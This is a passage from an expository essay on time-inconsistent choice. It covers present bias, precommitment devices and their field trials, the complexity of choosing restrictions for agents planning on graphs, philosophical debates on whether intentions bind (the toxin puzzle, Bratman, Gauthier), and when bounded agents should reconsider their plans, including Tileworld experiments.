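where u₀ is the utility it gets now, u₁ the utility it gets tomorrow, and so on. The full model also includes ordinary discounting, which doesn't cause the conflict.

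Suppose β is 0.5, and a task takes effort equivalent to a loss of 6 tomorrow and brings a benefit of 10 the day after. Today the task is worth 0.5 · (−6 + 10) = 2, so the agent plans to do it. Tomorrow it will be worth −6 + 0.5 · 10 = −1, so the agent will skip it unless skipping brings an immediate fine of more than 1. With a fine of 1.5, the later self prefers doing the task, at −1, to skipping it, at −1.5. The agent never pays the fine, and today's self would give up as much as 2 to have it in place.

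This agent fails because of its preferences. It knows every cost and adds them up correctly on both days, so more computation would not help it.

It isn't obvious that we should side with today's self. Strotz called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and thought the question of what such a person really wants has no clear answer. But he was inclined to trust people's decisions about future dates, provided none of those dates is close. Today's self meets that standard only roughly here, since the task is a day away. But it treats the two days alike, halving both the cost and the reward, so it ranks plans by their undiscounted totals.

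### Naive and sophisticated agents

Whether an agent wants a precommitment device depends on how it expects to choose later. A naive agent doesn't foresee its later choice, because it believes that it will have no present bias from tomorrow on. A sophisticated agent knows that it will be just as biased tomorrow. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) illustrates the difference with an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. Suppose that the burden of writing a report is 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and that β is again 0.5.

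On Thursday, the naive agent compares 1 now with 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.75 for Friday, so it waits. On Friday it compares 1.5 with 0.5 · 2.25 = 1.125, waits again, and ends up facing 2.25 on Saturday. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that it would wait on Friday, so it compares 1 now with 1.125 for Saturday and writes the report at once. This is Strotz's consistent planning, which needs no precommitment device.

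Foresight can also make things worse. Suppose an agent can cash in a bond on any one of six days, for 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86, 13.03 or 24.76, and is biased towards the present, so it values any later payment at half its amount. On day 5, it would take 13.03 because it values the next day's 24.76 at only 12.38. A sophisticated agent foresees this on day 4, so it compares 6.86 with half of 13.03 and would cash in then. The same reasoning applies on each earlier day, because each amount is slightly less than twice the one before, so the agent takes 1 on day 1. A naive agent expects to hold out until day 6, so it waits until day 5 and then takes 13.03.

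The sophisticated agent can fix this by banning just one choice, cashing in the bond on day 5. Day 4's self then compares 6.86 with half of 24.76 and waits, as do all the earlier selves, so the agent gets the full 24.76.

A naive agent sees no need for such a ban and wouldn't pay for one, but it may agree to a harmful contract because it expects never to pay the penalty. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) describes a model by Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi in which lenders exploit this. The loan's flexible terms lead borrowers to change their minds about repayment, so they pay later and pay more. Strotz also noted that precommitment doesn't always protect the future. Someone who borrows to spend now binds a later self to repay, and the arrangement works only because that self can't easily default.

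### Fines, bans and the value of a way out

A ban on skipping the task works as well as a fine if the agent is certain what the task will cost. Suppose, though, that with probability q the cost turns out to be 12, so that the task brings a net loss of 2. The agent learns the cost tomorrow, before it decides. The undiscounted payoffs are:

| | Task costs 6 | Task costs 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
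| No device | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine of 1.5 for skipping | 4 | −1.5 | 4 − 5.5q |
| Ban on skipping | 4 | −2 | 4 − 6q |
| Fine, waived if the cost is 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 − 4q |

The fine beats having no device when q is below 8/11 (about 0.73), and the ban does when q is below 2/3. The fine is better than the ban because paying it on a bad day loses the agent less than doing the task would. This holds only for small fines. With a fine of 5, the agent would still skip the expensive task, because doing it is worth −12 + 5 = −7 to the later self, which is worse than paying the fine. But the agent would then lose 5, instead of the 2 it would lose by doing the task. A fine above 7 works like a ban. The waiver would be best, but somebody has to check whether the task really is expensive.

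Strotz thought this kind of uncertainty explains why people don't precommit more often, since they also pay to keep their options open. An experiment in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) measured how often people pay for each. Participants could commit to a voucher that protected their privacy, or leave the choice until later, when a more valuable but more intrusive voucher might tempt them. When committing early had a small cost, 10% of participants paid it, and when keeping the choice open had a cost, 14.4% paid that.

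Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied the same trade-off for saving. They asked which part of their budget people should leave open to themselves if they expect both temptation and real needs that they can't yet foresee. For example, suppose someone has 120 to divide between spending c and saving s, with the payoff

w · ln c + ln s

where w is ½ in an ordinary month and 3 in an emergency. The early self wants to spend 40 in an ordinary month and 90 in an emergency. The later self halves the second term, so it would spend 60 or about 103. A rule that it must save at least 30 corrects the overspending in an emergency but not in an ordinary month. If it can only save exactly 80 or exactly 30, however, it picks the amount the early self wants in both cases. Nobody else has to know which kind of month it is.

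With many possible degrees of need, a menu can't usually match the early self's wishes so exactly. Amador and colleagues found that the best set of options always includes a minimum level of savings. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of Amador and colleagues' other results and showed that the best arrangement can include penalties that benefit nobody, which may even fall on people in the greatest need. A fine of 1.5 on a day when the task costs 12 is such a penalty. Paying it is pure waste, but the agent accepts that risk because the fine makes it do the task on ordinary days.

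### Savings accounts and smoking contracts

Two well-known field trials took place at the same rural bank in the Philippines. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) designed an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount chosen in advance. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the main difference. The bank made exceptions for documented emergencies such as a hospital stay or a death in the family, much like the waiver in the table.

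The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group, a difference equal to about 81% of what clients had held at the start. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open an account, as the theory of sophisticated agents predicts.

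The evidence that the restriction itself caused this growth is weaker. A third group received visits encouraging them to save but no offer of the account, and the difference in average savings between them and clients offered the account could have been due to chance. However, clients offered the account were 5.6 percentage points more likely than this third group to have increased their savings at all, a statistically significant difference. The account also didn't make anyone deposit money. Clients could arrange automatic transfers, but only two of the 202 did.

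*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher device on smokers. Those who signed up deposited money for six months and got it back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine. If they failed or didn't take the test, the bank gave the money to charity. Of the smokers offered the contract, 11% signed. They deposited 550 pesos on average, about a fifth of a month's income.

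Smokers knew the date of the six-month test in advance, so they could pass by abstaining for a few days. The researchers therefore also held a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake. In the control group, 8.9% to 14.7% passed. The pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among smokers offered the contract. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who couldn't be found or who refused the test.

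But 66% of those who signed the contract failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. The people who signed and passed made up less than 4% of those offered the contract, so they could not alone have produced an effect much larger than 3.4 points. Giné and colleagues suggest that some who failed may still have benefited, since several reported spending less on cigarettes.

### Choosing the wrong contract

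People can also choose devices that are too weak. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports a trial in the Philippines of a savings account that required regular instalments. Clients chose both their savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Bank savings rose substantially on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

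The task with a cost of 6 shows how a small error can do this. Suppose the agent's true β is 0.5, but it thinks β is 0.55. It expects its later self to value the task at −6 + 5.5 = −0.5, so it arranges a fine of 0.6. The later self actually values the task at −1, so it skips the task and pays the fine. A fine slightly above 1 would have gained the agent 4, but one slightly below 1 would lose it almost 1. Someone who isn't sure how tempted they will be should therefore choose a larger fine than seems necessary, or no fine at all.

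Others may take up a device without needing one. Economists have often treated demand for commitment as evidence that people are present-biased and know it, as *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. Carrera, Royer and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, using a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 participants. Many people accepted contracts that penalised them for going too rarely, and they did exercise more. But about half of them also accepted contracts that penalised them for going too often, and few people can have good reason to want both.

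People's present bias had little to do with whether they took a contract. When Carrera and colleagues gave participants information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, whereas the standard theory predicts a rise. They attribute much of the demand to mistaken beliefs and uncertainty about what a contract was worth to the person taking it. They estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and that a simple subsidy for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

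The share of people who accept contracts with penalties varies widely. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* cites a 2022 list of 14 studies in which 11% to 73% of people accepted one, with an average of 22%. It also cites a 2019 study in which the people with the most inconsistent preferences were the least likely to want commitment. If that is typical, many of the people who could gain most from voluntary devices don't use them.

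A designer can avoid low take-up by making the device compulsory. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes a learning platform that admitted students only with a current booking and recorded whether they kept it. The scheme succeeded, whereas an earlier randomised trial of unenforced scheduling elsewhere had found no effect. But students were not randomly assigned to the new scheme, and it may have worked because the rule was binding, because students were monitored or because it applied to everyone. It is also less like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, because the platform imposed the restriction on the students.

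### Present-biased planning as a path through a graph

These trials each involve one or two decisions. To study longer projects, Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a project as a graph. Its points are states of progress, its arrows are actions with costs, and the agent has to get from a start to a goal. At each point, a naive agent looks for the path to the goal with the lowest perceived cost:

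cost of the first step + β · (cost of all later steps)

The agent takes the first step of the path with the lowest perceived cost and then recalculates. If there is a reward r at the goal, the agent gives up whenever the lowest perceived cost is greater than β · r.

In one example, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16 units, and β is 0.5, so she continues as long as the perceived effort is at most 8.

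In week 1, she plans to do nothing that week and one project in each of the next two, for a perceived cost of 1 + 0.5 · (4 + 4) = 5. In week 2, keeping to this plan has a perceived cost of 4 + 0.5 · 4 = 6, while leaving both projects until week 3 has a lower perceived cost of 1 + 0.5 · 9 = 5.5, so she waits. In week 3, she faces a cost of 9, which is more than 8, and drops out. If the instructor requires the first project by the end of week 2, this removes one state from the graph, the one where she reaches week 3 with both projects left. She then does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes, at a total cost of 9.

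Without such help, a naive agent can do far more work than necessary. Suppose waiting takes no effort, but the effort needed to finish a task grows by 90% each day. With β = 0.5, finishing tomorrow always looks slightly easier than finishing today, so the agent waits until the deadline. If that is ten days away, finishing takes about 613 units of effort instead of 1. Kleinberg and Oren prove that whenever the excess effort grows exponentially with the size of the graph, the graph must contain a large structure of this kind, with many successive chances to postpone and a way to finish from each.

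Sophistication limits the damage when an agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible, or twice the lowest if β is 0.5. If the agent underestimates its bias even slightly, its loss can again grow exponentially. If it overestimates its bias, the bound rises only enough to match the overestimate. When the agent is collecting rewards, sophistication can do more harm than naivety, as in the bond example. A naive agent always gets at least a fraction β of the best reward, while a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small share.

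Devices can help the sophisticated agent a great deal in that case. If it can add direct routes to later states, like an account that stays locked until a chosen date, it can secure at least β/n of the best reward, where n is the number of states. Deleting options can also help, but the general guarantee is weaker. By deleting at most a tenth of the arrows, the agent can secure at least 1/n²⁰ of the best reward, which is tiny but no longer exponentially small.

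### How hard it is to pick the right restrictions

One deadline was enough for the student, but in a large graph it is hard to find the right options to remove to help a naive agent. Albers and Kraft (2016) proved in *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* that, for any β strictly between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of removals will get the agent to the goal with a given reward. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of √n/4 of the smallest reward that would suffice, where n is the number of states. For a graph with 10,000 states, that factor is 25.

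The designer can't always just remove everything except one good path, because a naive agent may need an option that it will never use. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of someone who takes up the violin only because they hope to become a concert violinist. They later find the necessary practice too demanding, but they don't quit because they can still play for pleasure.

Fomin and Strømme (2019) show in *Time-inconsistent Planning* that an algorithm can find the lowest-cost suitable path in linear time if the designer has to leave exactly one path, but that the problem becomes NP-complete if even one point on the way may offer a choice. However, their proof of NP-completeness relies on costs of vastly different sizes. If the costs are whole numbers of moderate size and the number of choice points is fixed, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, so simple schemes for ordinary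 projects may be easy to design.

A sophisticated agent makes the designer's work much easier. It has no mistaken expectations, so if it would follow a path in a large graph, it would still follow that path after all the others were removed. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to find the best removals in polynomial time. Their algorithm works backwards from the goal. At each state, it considers the continuations the agent would accept and keeps the one with the lowest total edge weight.

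Fines are more flexible than removals. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, show that the reward needed with the best set of removals can be up to 1/β times the reward needed with the best fines. Good fines are also easier to find. A polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a factor of 2 of the best result, although getting within about 8% is NP-hard. Once the designer has chosen a suitable path, they only need to fine each step away from it by just enough to make leaving unattractive, and the agent never pays. But this assumes that the designer knows β and every cost in advance. Otherwise the agent may leave the path and pay the fine, as the smokers who lost their deposits did.

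### Binding a self that has thought for longer

A precommitment device changes the later self's options or payoffs, so it can also help when the earlier and later selves disagree for a reason other than present bias. One example is the contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars for refusing Omega. An agent that can sign it before the coin toss never has to pay the forfeit.

Removing options can also save computation. An agent with ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 possible plans, but only 64 if it fixes four decisions in advance. But choosing the restrictions may take as much computation as they save. In Kleinberg and Oren's graphs, an unbiased agent can find the shortest path in linear time, while finding the best options to remove for a naive agent is NP-hard. A bounded agent therefore gains most from restrictions that are easy to find, such as a deadline.

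The case for siding with the early self doesn't apply as easily to bounded agents. In the basic model of present bias, the later self knows nothing that the early self doesn't, so little is lost by overruling it, but a bounded agent's later self has usually thought for longer. Suppose an agent without present bias expects a task to take effort worth 6 and bring a benefit worth 10, but its later self calculates further and concludes that the benefit is worth only 3. If the later self is right, a ban on skipping the task leaves the agent worse off by 3. If the later self has miscalculated, a fine of 1.5 for skipping won't correct the mistake, because the fine still looks better than a loss of 3. A fine above 3 would correct it, but would also force the task on a later self that had calculated correctly. More time to think, or a second opinion, would help whether the later self was right or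 wrong.

Devices also need someone to enforce them. Ulysses relied on a crew that couldn't hear the song, and the bank in the Philippines had to send staff to collect deposits and test urine. Even so, Ashraf and colleagues point out that a client with a savings target could have unlocked the account by borrowing the shortfall for five minutes, though they found no sign that anyone did. An agent that can't find or afford a reliable enforcer must depend on its own intentions.

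## Can a plan bind an agent without any outside device?

An intention needs no outside device, but the agent can drop it at any time. If the agent later wants something else, it needs some reason to carry on with the plan. Philosophers disagree about whether the plan itself can be that reason.

### Three ways to face a later self

Suppose someone with an early shift tomorrow has an invitation to dinner tonight. They can stay at home, or they can go and then decide at ten o'clock whether to leave or stay until three. In the afternoon, going and leaving at ten looks best. By ten, they will be enjoying themselves and will care less about the morning:

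| Outcome | Value in the afternoon | Value at ten o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 3 |
| Go and leave at ten | 10 | 6 |
| Go and stay until three | 0 | 8 |

A myopic agent ignores the coming change. It goes to dinner expecting to leave at ten, but stays until three and gets the outcome that, in the afternoon, it had valued at 0.

A sophisticated agent takes its later choices into account when it plans, as in Strotz's consistent planning. It knows if it goes, it will stay until three, so it compares 0 with 4 and stays at home. The economist Peter Hammond analysed this kind of choice in 1976 with the example of a potential addict, who would like to try a drug and then stop but knows they wouldn't stop.

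A resolute agent goes to dinner and leaves at ten because that was the plan. Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

Hammond later argued for expected utility from a principle he called consequentialism. As *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* explains, the principle requires consequences to explain an agent's behaviour in every decision tree, including the part of a tree that remains after some moves. At ten o'clock, the agent should therefore choose as if the evening were just beginning and its only options were leaving or staying. McClennen instead holds that an agent with a plan is in a different position from one just offered the same two options.

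McClennen can point out that both selves rank the resolute agent's evening above the sophisticated agent's, the early self by 10 to 4 and the later self by 6 to 3. But by ten o'clock the agent can no longer choose to have stayed at home, and the later self prefers abandoning the plan, worth 8, to keeping it, worth 6. The later self is like the hitchhiker who has reached town and would like to keep the money.

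The methods also require different amounts of computation. A sophisticated agent has to predict its choice at every later point before making its first. A resolute agent can skip those predictions if it can count on itself to follow its plan.

### Plans as a way to save thinking

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that agents with limited time need plans even if their preferences never change. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who has decided to attend a meeting. She no longer has to weigh everything she could do with that hour. She works out how to get there on time, dismisses anything that would make her late, and plans the rest of her day assuming she will be there.

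Such plans are mostly partial. She may decide to buy a book today without deciding how to get to the shop or whether to pay by card. This leaves the details to a later self who will know more, and it keeps her other plans flexible. For example, she can still plan to spend all her cash on lunch, which she couldn't do if she had already decided to pay cash for the book.

To do this, plans must be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, and the agent must fill in the necessary steps in time. Plans must also be stable, since a plan that the agent keeps reconsidering saves no thought. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains that Bratman treats such standards as demands of rationality, so an agent that ignores them is reasoning badly about what to do.

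A plan can reduce the number of combinations an agent has to evaluate. Suppose an agent has five questions to settle, with four options for each, which makes 1,024 combinations. It settles the most important question first by comparing its four options, and its choice rules out two options for each of the other questions. That leaves 16 combinations, so the agent makes 20 evaluations in all. But the first choice may rule out the best combination, because the agent made that choice without considering how it would combine with the others. Planning in stages therefore works well when the main decision matters much more than how it fits with the rest. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* similarly argues that a realistic agent should choose its actions by choosing plans but can't aim to find the best plan.

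So far, a plan could be just a record of the agent's past thinking. An agent that remembers spending an hour choosing a route has a good reason to use it, whichever theory of intentions is right. Bratman's theory faces a harder test when thinking hasn't shown which option is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Kay, who can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. She still can't rank them when a seventh day is added to the holiday, so the original options aren't equal in value.

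Suppose Kay signs up for the course and pays a deposit that would have covered a seventh day of holiday. A week later she cancels and takes the six-day holiday. Each decision was permissible when she made it, but she ends up with six days at the beach when she could have had seven. John Broome described the same pattern in the story of Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice his son and may turn back at the foot of the mountain, by which point the trust between them is already damaged. Kay can avoid the loss by sticking to a plan unless she finds something wrong with it. The plan does more than record a judgement, because Kay never judged the course to be better.

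### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that separates the value of having an intention from the value of acting on it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free to change your mind. The offer rules out outside penalties, hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts.

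Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the money is for intending at midnight to drink it, whether or not they later do. By the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this at midnight, so you expect not to drink the toxin, and someone who expects that doesn't intend to drink it. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely agree, with a few exceptions, that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

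Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, any more than they can believe something just because the belief would be useful. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the action, and a reward for intending to act is not a reason to act. When reasons to intend conflict with reasons to act, the agent has to give up a rational intention, a rational action or its accurate view of the situation.

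The puzzle resembles Parfit's Hitchhiker, since in both cases the benefit comes before the cost. But the hitchhiker's driver predicts what the agent will do, while the billionaire rewards only a state of mind at midnight. An agent that sincerely intended to drink and then unexpectedly changed its mind would keep the money and avoid the illness. It can't plan to do this, because an agent that plans to change its mind doesn't sincerely intend to drink.

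Less exotic cases have the same structure. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, imagines an offer of thirty dollars now for mowing someone's lawn over the next ten weeks while they are away. Few of us would call it irrational to agree sincerely, take the money and then mow the lawn. But someone who has agreed also has a promise to keep and perhaps a reputation to protect, so the intention may not be the only reason to mow. Mintoff also discusses an example by Howard Sobel that isolates the effect of the intention. Someone pays you a nickel if you now intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. Handing it over is a slight bother and brings no further reward. Mintoff thinks a rational agent could form that intention and then act on it.

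### Can an intention create a reason?

The usual objection is that if deciding to do something gave us a reason to do it, we could make any foolish act more reasonable just by deciding on it. Sobel remarked that an orthodox Bayesian might call this magic. He suggested instead that a person could make themselves unable to act otherwise by sheer will, as if they had handcuffed themselves to a stove to avoid answering the door. Mintoff replies that such a lock is not an intention. A person in handcuffs may struggle to reach the door, and can't get free even if they realise they have made a mistake. Someone with an intention is in favour of the action, works out how to carry it out, and can reconsider if they learn something new. An inner lock would still be a precommitment device, though one inside the agent's head.

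Brian Hedden's time-slice view, which he defends in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), leaves even less room for plans to bind. It holds that what an agent ought to do now depends only on its present attitudes, so its past decisions have no special authority. If two people have the same beliefs and desires now, the same action is rational for both, even if only one decided on it yesterday. Part of his argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine made two copies of a person, it might be unclear whether either copy was the original, but each could work out what to do without settling that question.

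The time-slice view is compatible with most of the practical case for planning. A bounded agent remembers having thought the matter through and believes that thinking it through again would take a lot of effort. These present attitudes give it a present reason to follow the plan. The view is less helpful for Kay, since she remembers only that neither option was better. Hedden can answer that her loss doesn't show that any of her choices was irrational, just as the members of a team can each choose rationally and still do badly together. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help Kay avoid the loss.

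Bratman replies that an agent deciding whether to abandon a plan should also consider how it will later view the decision. If it would regret abandoning the plan, and the regret would not be misguided, it should normally keep to the plan. The dinner guest will be glad the next morning to have left at ten, so they should leave. But in the toxin case, an agent who has received the million and didn't drink will have nothing to regret the next day, so Bratman's condition gives no support for drinking.

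The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this condition to Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears an electric device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for 10,000 dollars, but he can never go back down for good. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so taking the money always looks worthwhile, yet at the top he would have ten million dollars and be in excruciating pain. Bratman thinks he should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman answer that he needs no such plan, as long as he stops early enough. Likewise, someone browsing the web instead of writing a memo can stop at any of many moments, although one more second would never make the difference. They seem right that a plan isn't strictly necessary, but with a fixed stopping point he doesn't have to work out every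 week whether he can take one more step.

David Gauthier goes further than Bratman. He allows an agent to commit itself to an action that will not be best when the time comes, and then to consider only actions that fit the commitment, provided that keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had never made one. At ten, the dinner guest compares 6 for leaving with 3 for having stayed at home, and so keeps to the plan and leaves. The millionaire should drink, because a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither.

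Gauthier's condition and updateless decision theory sometimes give different results. Both require payment in Parfit's Hitchhiker, since paying 10,000 dollars is better than dying in the desert. But in Counterfactual Mugging, once the coin has landed tails, an agent that keeps its commitment to pay is 10 dollars worse off than if it had never made one. Gauthier's condition therefore doesn't require the agent to pay, though updateless decision theory does. The condition gives a principled rule to someone who wants to keep commitments only when they have done some good in the actual world.

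Critics deny that a good reason to form an intention is also a good reason to act on it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects both Gauthier's argument and the idea that an intention binds like a promise to oneself. Gauthier and McClennen judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agents who use them, and count an action as rational if it comes from the best one. Their critics judge each action by the reasons for it at the time. The toxin puzzle can't settle this dispute, because many people find it absurd to drink the toxin when the money is already in the bank.

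Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), offers a reply that needs no new kind of reason. He focuses on resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand temptations they expect. The question for the dinner guest at ten is then whether to think about staying at all. If they thought it over, they might well conclude that they should stay, because temptation affects judgement as well as desire. But they can have good reason not to reopen the question, and if they don't, they will leave as planned.

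Holton's idea suits bounded agents, which must leave most questions closed anyway. Suppose an agent habitually reopens a plan only when something unexpected happens. The million dollars arrives as expected, so the agent drinks the toxin, and because it can foresee this at midnight, it can sincerely intend to drink. But it would also notice that reconsidering takes a few seconds and would spare it a day of illness, so a habit that exists to save effort protects the plan only weakly here.

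The proposal that an agent make one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, treats updateless choice as cooperation with one's past self. On this reading, standard decision theory can be right about which action best serves the agent's present preferences, while the updateless agent follows a different standard for acting correctly. The proposal's author compares this to telling oneself at night to get up early and then doing so despite not feeling like it. The author prefers the usual updateless account and doubts that the reinterpretation ultimately avoids the metaphysical questions.

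"Cooperation" describes the dinner well, because the early self gave the later self an evening out and the later self can return the favour by leaving at ten. It fits Counterfactual Mugging less well, since the agent that loses the toss has received nothing. A defender of the time-slice view could also say that a past self is like another person, so loyalty to it may be admirable but rationality doesn't require it. The proposal may make updateless choices easier to understand, but someone who feels no such loyalty still has no reason to pay.

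### A filter for new options

Even an agent that keeps its plans must sometimes reopen them, because it made them without knowing everything that would happen. Bratman and colleagues designed an architecture for deciding when. One component looks for ways to complete the agent's existing plans, and another looks for opportunities and threats in the surroundings. Every option from either component then goes through a compatibility filter. The agent fully considers options that fit its plans and normally ignores those that conflict with them.

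A second mechanism, the filter override, runs alongside the filter and lists conditions, such as a large possible saving, under which the agent will weigh a conflicting option against its plan. Both checks must take much less work than full deliberation, or they would defeat their purpose. The filter may therefore be crude: it might reject any option that overlaps in time with a planned action, even if this sometimes blocks a harmless one.

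Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a terminal's display by replacing the picture tube:

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Was it worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, she saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, deciding took longer than it was worth |
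| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, she only lost time |
| A different spare tube, worse than hers | Ignores it | Yes |
| A slightly better spare tube, easy to compare | Ignores it | No |
| A slightly better spare tube, hard to compare | Ignores it | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube and would have switched if she had thought about it, yet she was right not to think about it. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in the face of a conflicting option and bold when it doesn't. No override can always be right about when to deliberate. If it allowed deliberation exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie could skip the deliberation and change her plan whenever the override was triggered. A real override can reduce needless deliberation only by missing more worthwhile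 changes, and vice versa.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers tested these ideas in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores by reaching them or filling them with tiles before they disappear. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish each plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsider constantly. Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, but cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

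Martha Pollack, one of the designers of the filter architecture, repeated the test in a more complex world, which she describes in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and it scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. The experiment covered 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

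The advantage of commitment first grew with the rate of change and then shrank. In a slow world, few new options appeared and the agent had plenty of time to consider them. As the world sped up, the agent lost more by stopping to think, so commitment helped more. In a very fast world, the agent could complete only a few tasks, so missing a good one did more damage. Beyond a certain point, extra commitment brought no improvement.

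In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge also varied how long planning took, setting it at 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. Their agents moved around a 20 by 20 grid for 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in worlds that changed slowly, but the cautious agent overtook it once the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent did worst, because it made a new plan before every move.

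These results fit together if what matters most is how much time thinking takes. Rapid change gives an agent more reasons to reconsider, but it also makes slow thinking more dangerous. In a fast-changing world, cautious agents do better than bold ones if reconsidering takes no time, but they can do worse if it does. Thinking took time for Pollack's agents, which may explain why the cautious ones never came out ahead.

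Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides when to reconsider. It divides the average distance to a point on the grid by the number of holes that have probably appeared since it last reconsidered. If its target is closer than the result, it keeps going. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, for example, it keeps going when its target is less than 5 steps away. When the planning cost was zero, this agent did better than the other two agents at every rate of change. At a planning cost of 4, it scored about as well as the bold agent while making far fewer moves.

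As planning became slower, the adaptive agent replanned sooner. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can change while the agent is planning. But the rule they used in Tileworld never subtracts the time a new plan would take, so this behaviour isn't good evidence that an agent should review its plans more often when reviews take longer. The programmers also told the agent how quickly holes appear, which a real agent would have to learn.

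### How long to wait between reviews

A simple model shows how often an agent should review its plan, given the payoff it loses by planning and the rate at which the world changes. Suppose the agent loses 8 units of payoff each time it makes a new plan. At each step, there is a 0.01 chance that the world changes and makes the current plan stale. The agent then loses 4 units per step until it replaces the plan. It can't tell that its plan is stale without reviewing it, so it makes a new plan every k steps.

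Spread over k steps, planning costs 8/k per step. The plan is fresh on the first step, and has about a 0.01 chance of being stale on the second, 0.02 on the third, and so on up to 0.01 · (k − 1) on the last. The average of these chances is 0.005 · (k − 1), and multiplying by 4 gives the expected loss. The total cost per step is therefore about

8/k + 0.02 · (k − 1)

| Steps between reviews | Planning cost per step | Expected loss from stale plans | Total |
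|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.08 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The lowest cost is about 0.78 per step, at k = 20, compared with 8 for an agent that replans at every step. An agent that never reviews its plan will eventually lose almost 4 per step. For a planning cost C, a chance of change p and a loss L, the best interval is roughly

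k = √(2C / (p · L))

If planning takes four times as much effort, the agent should wait twice as long between reviews. If the world changes four times as fast, it should wait half as long. The agent doesn't need accurate numbers. If it overestimates the rate of change by a factor of four, it reviews every 10 steps instead of every 20, and its loss rises only from 0.78 to 0.98.

A test for change that uses few resources can do even better, which is the argument for a filter override. Suppose the agent can detect at once when its plan becomes stale, and replans only then. The test uses 0.1 per step and planning uses 0.01 · 8 = 0.08 on average, for a total of 0.18 per step. But false alarms quickly erase this advantage. If the test also goes off on 8% of the steps when nothing has changed, the extra planning uses about 0.63 per step, and the agent would do slightly better by ignoring the test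 and reviewing its plan every 20 steps.

### The value of a computation

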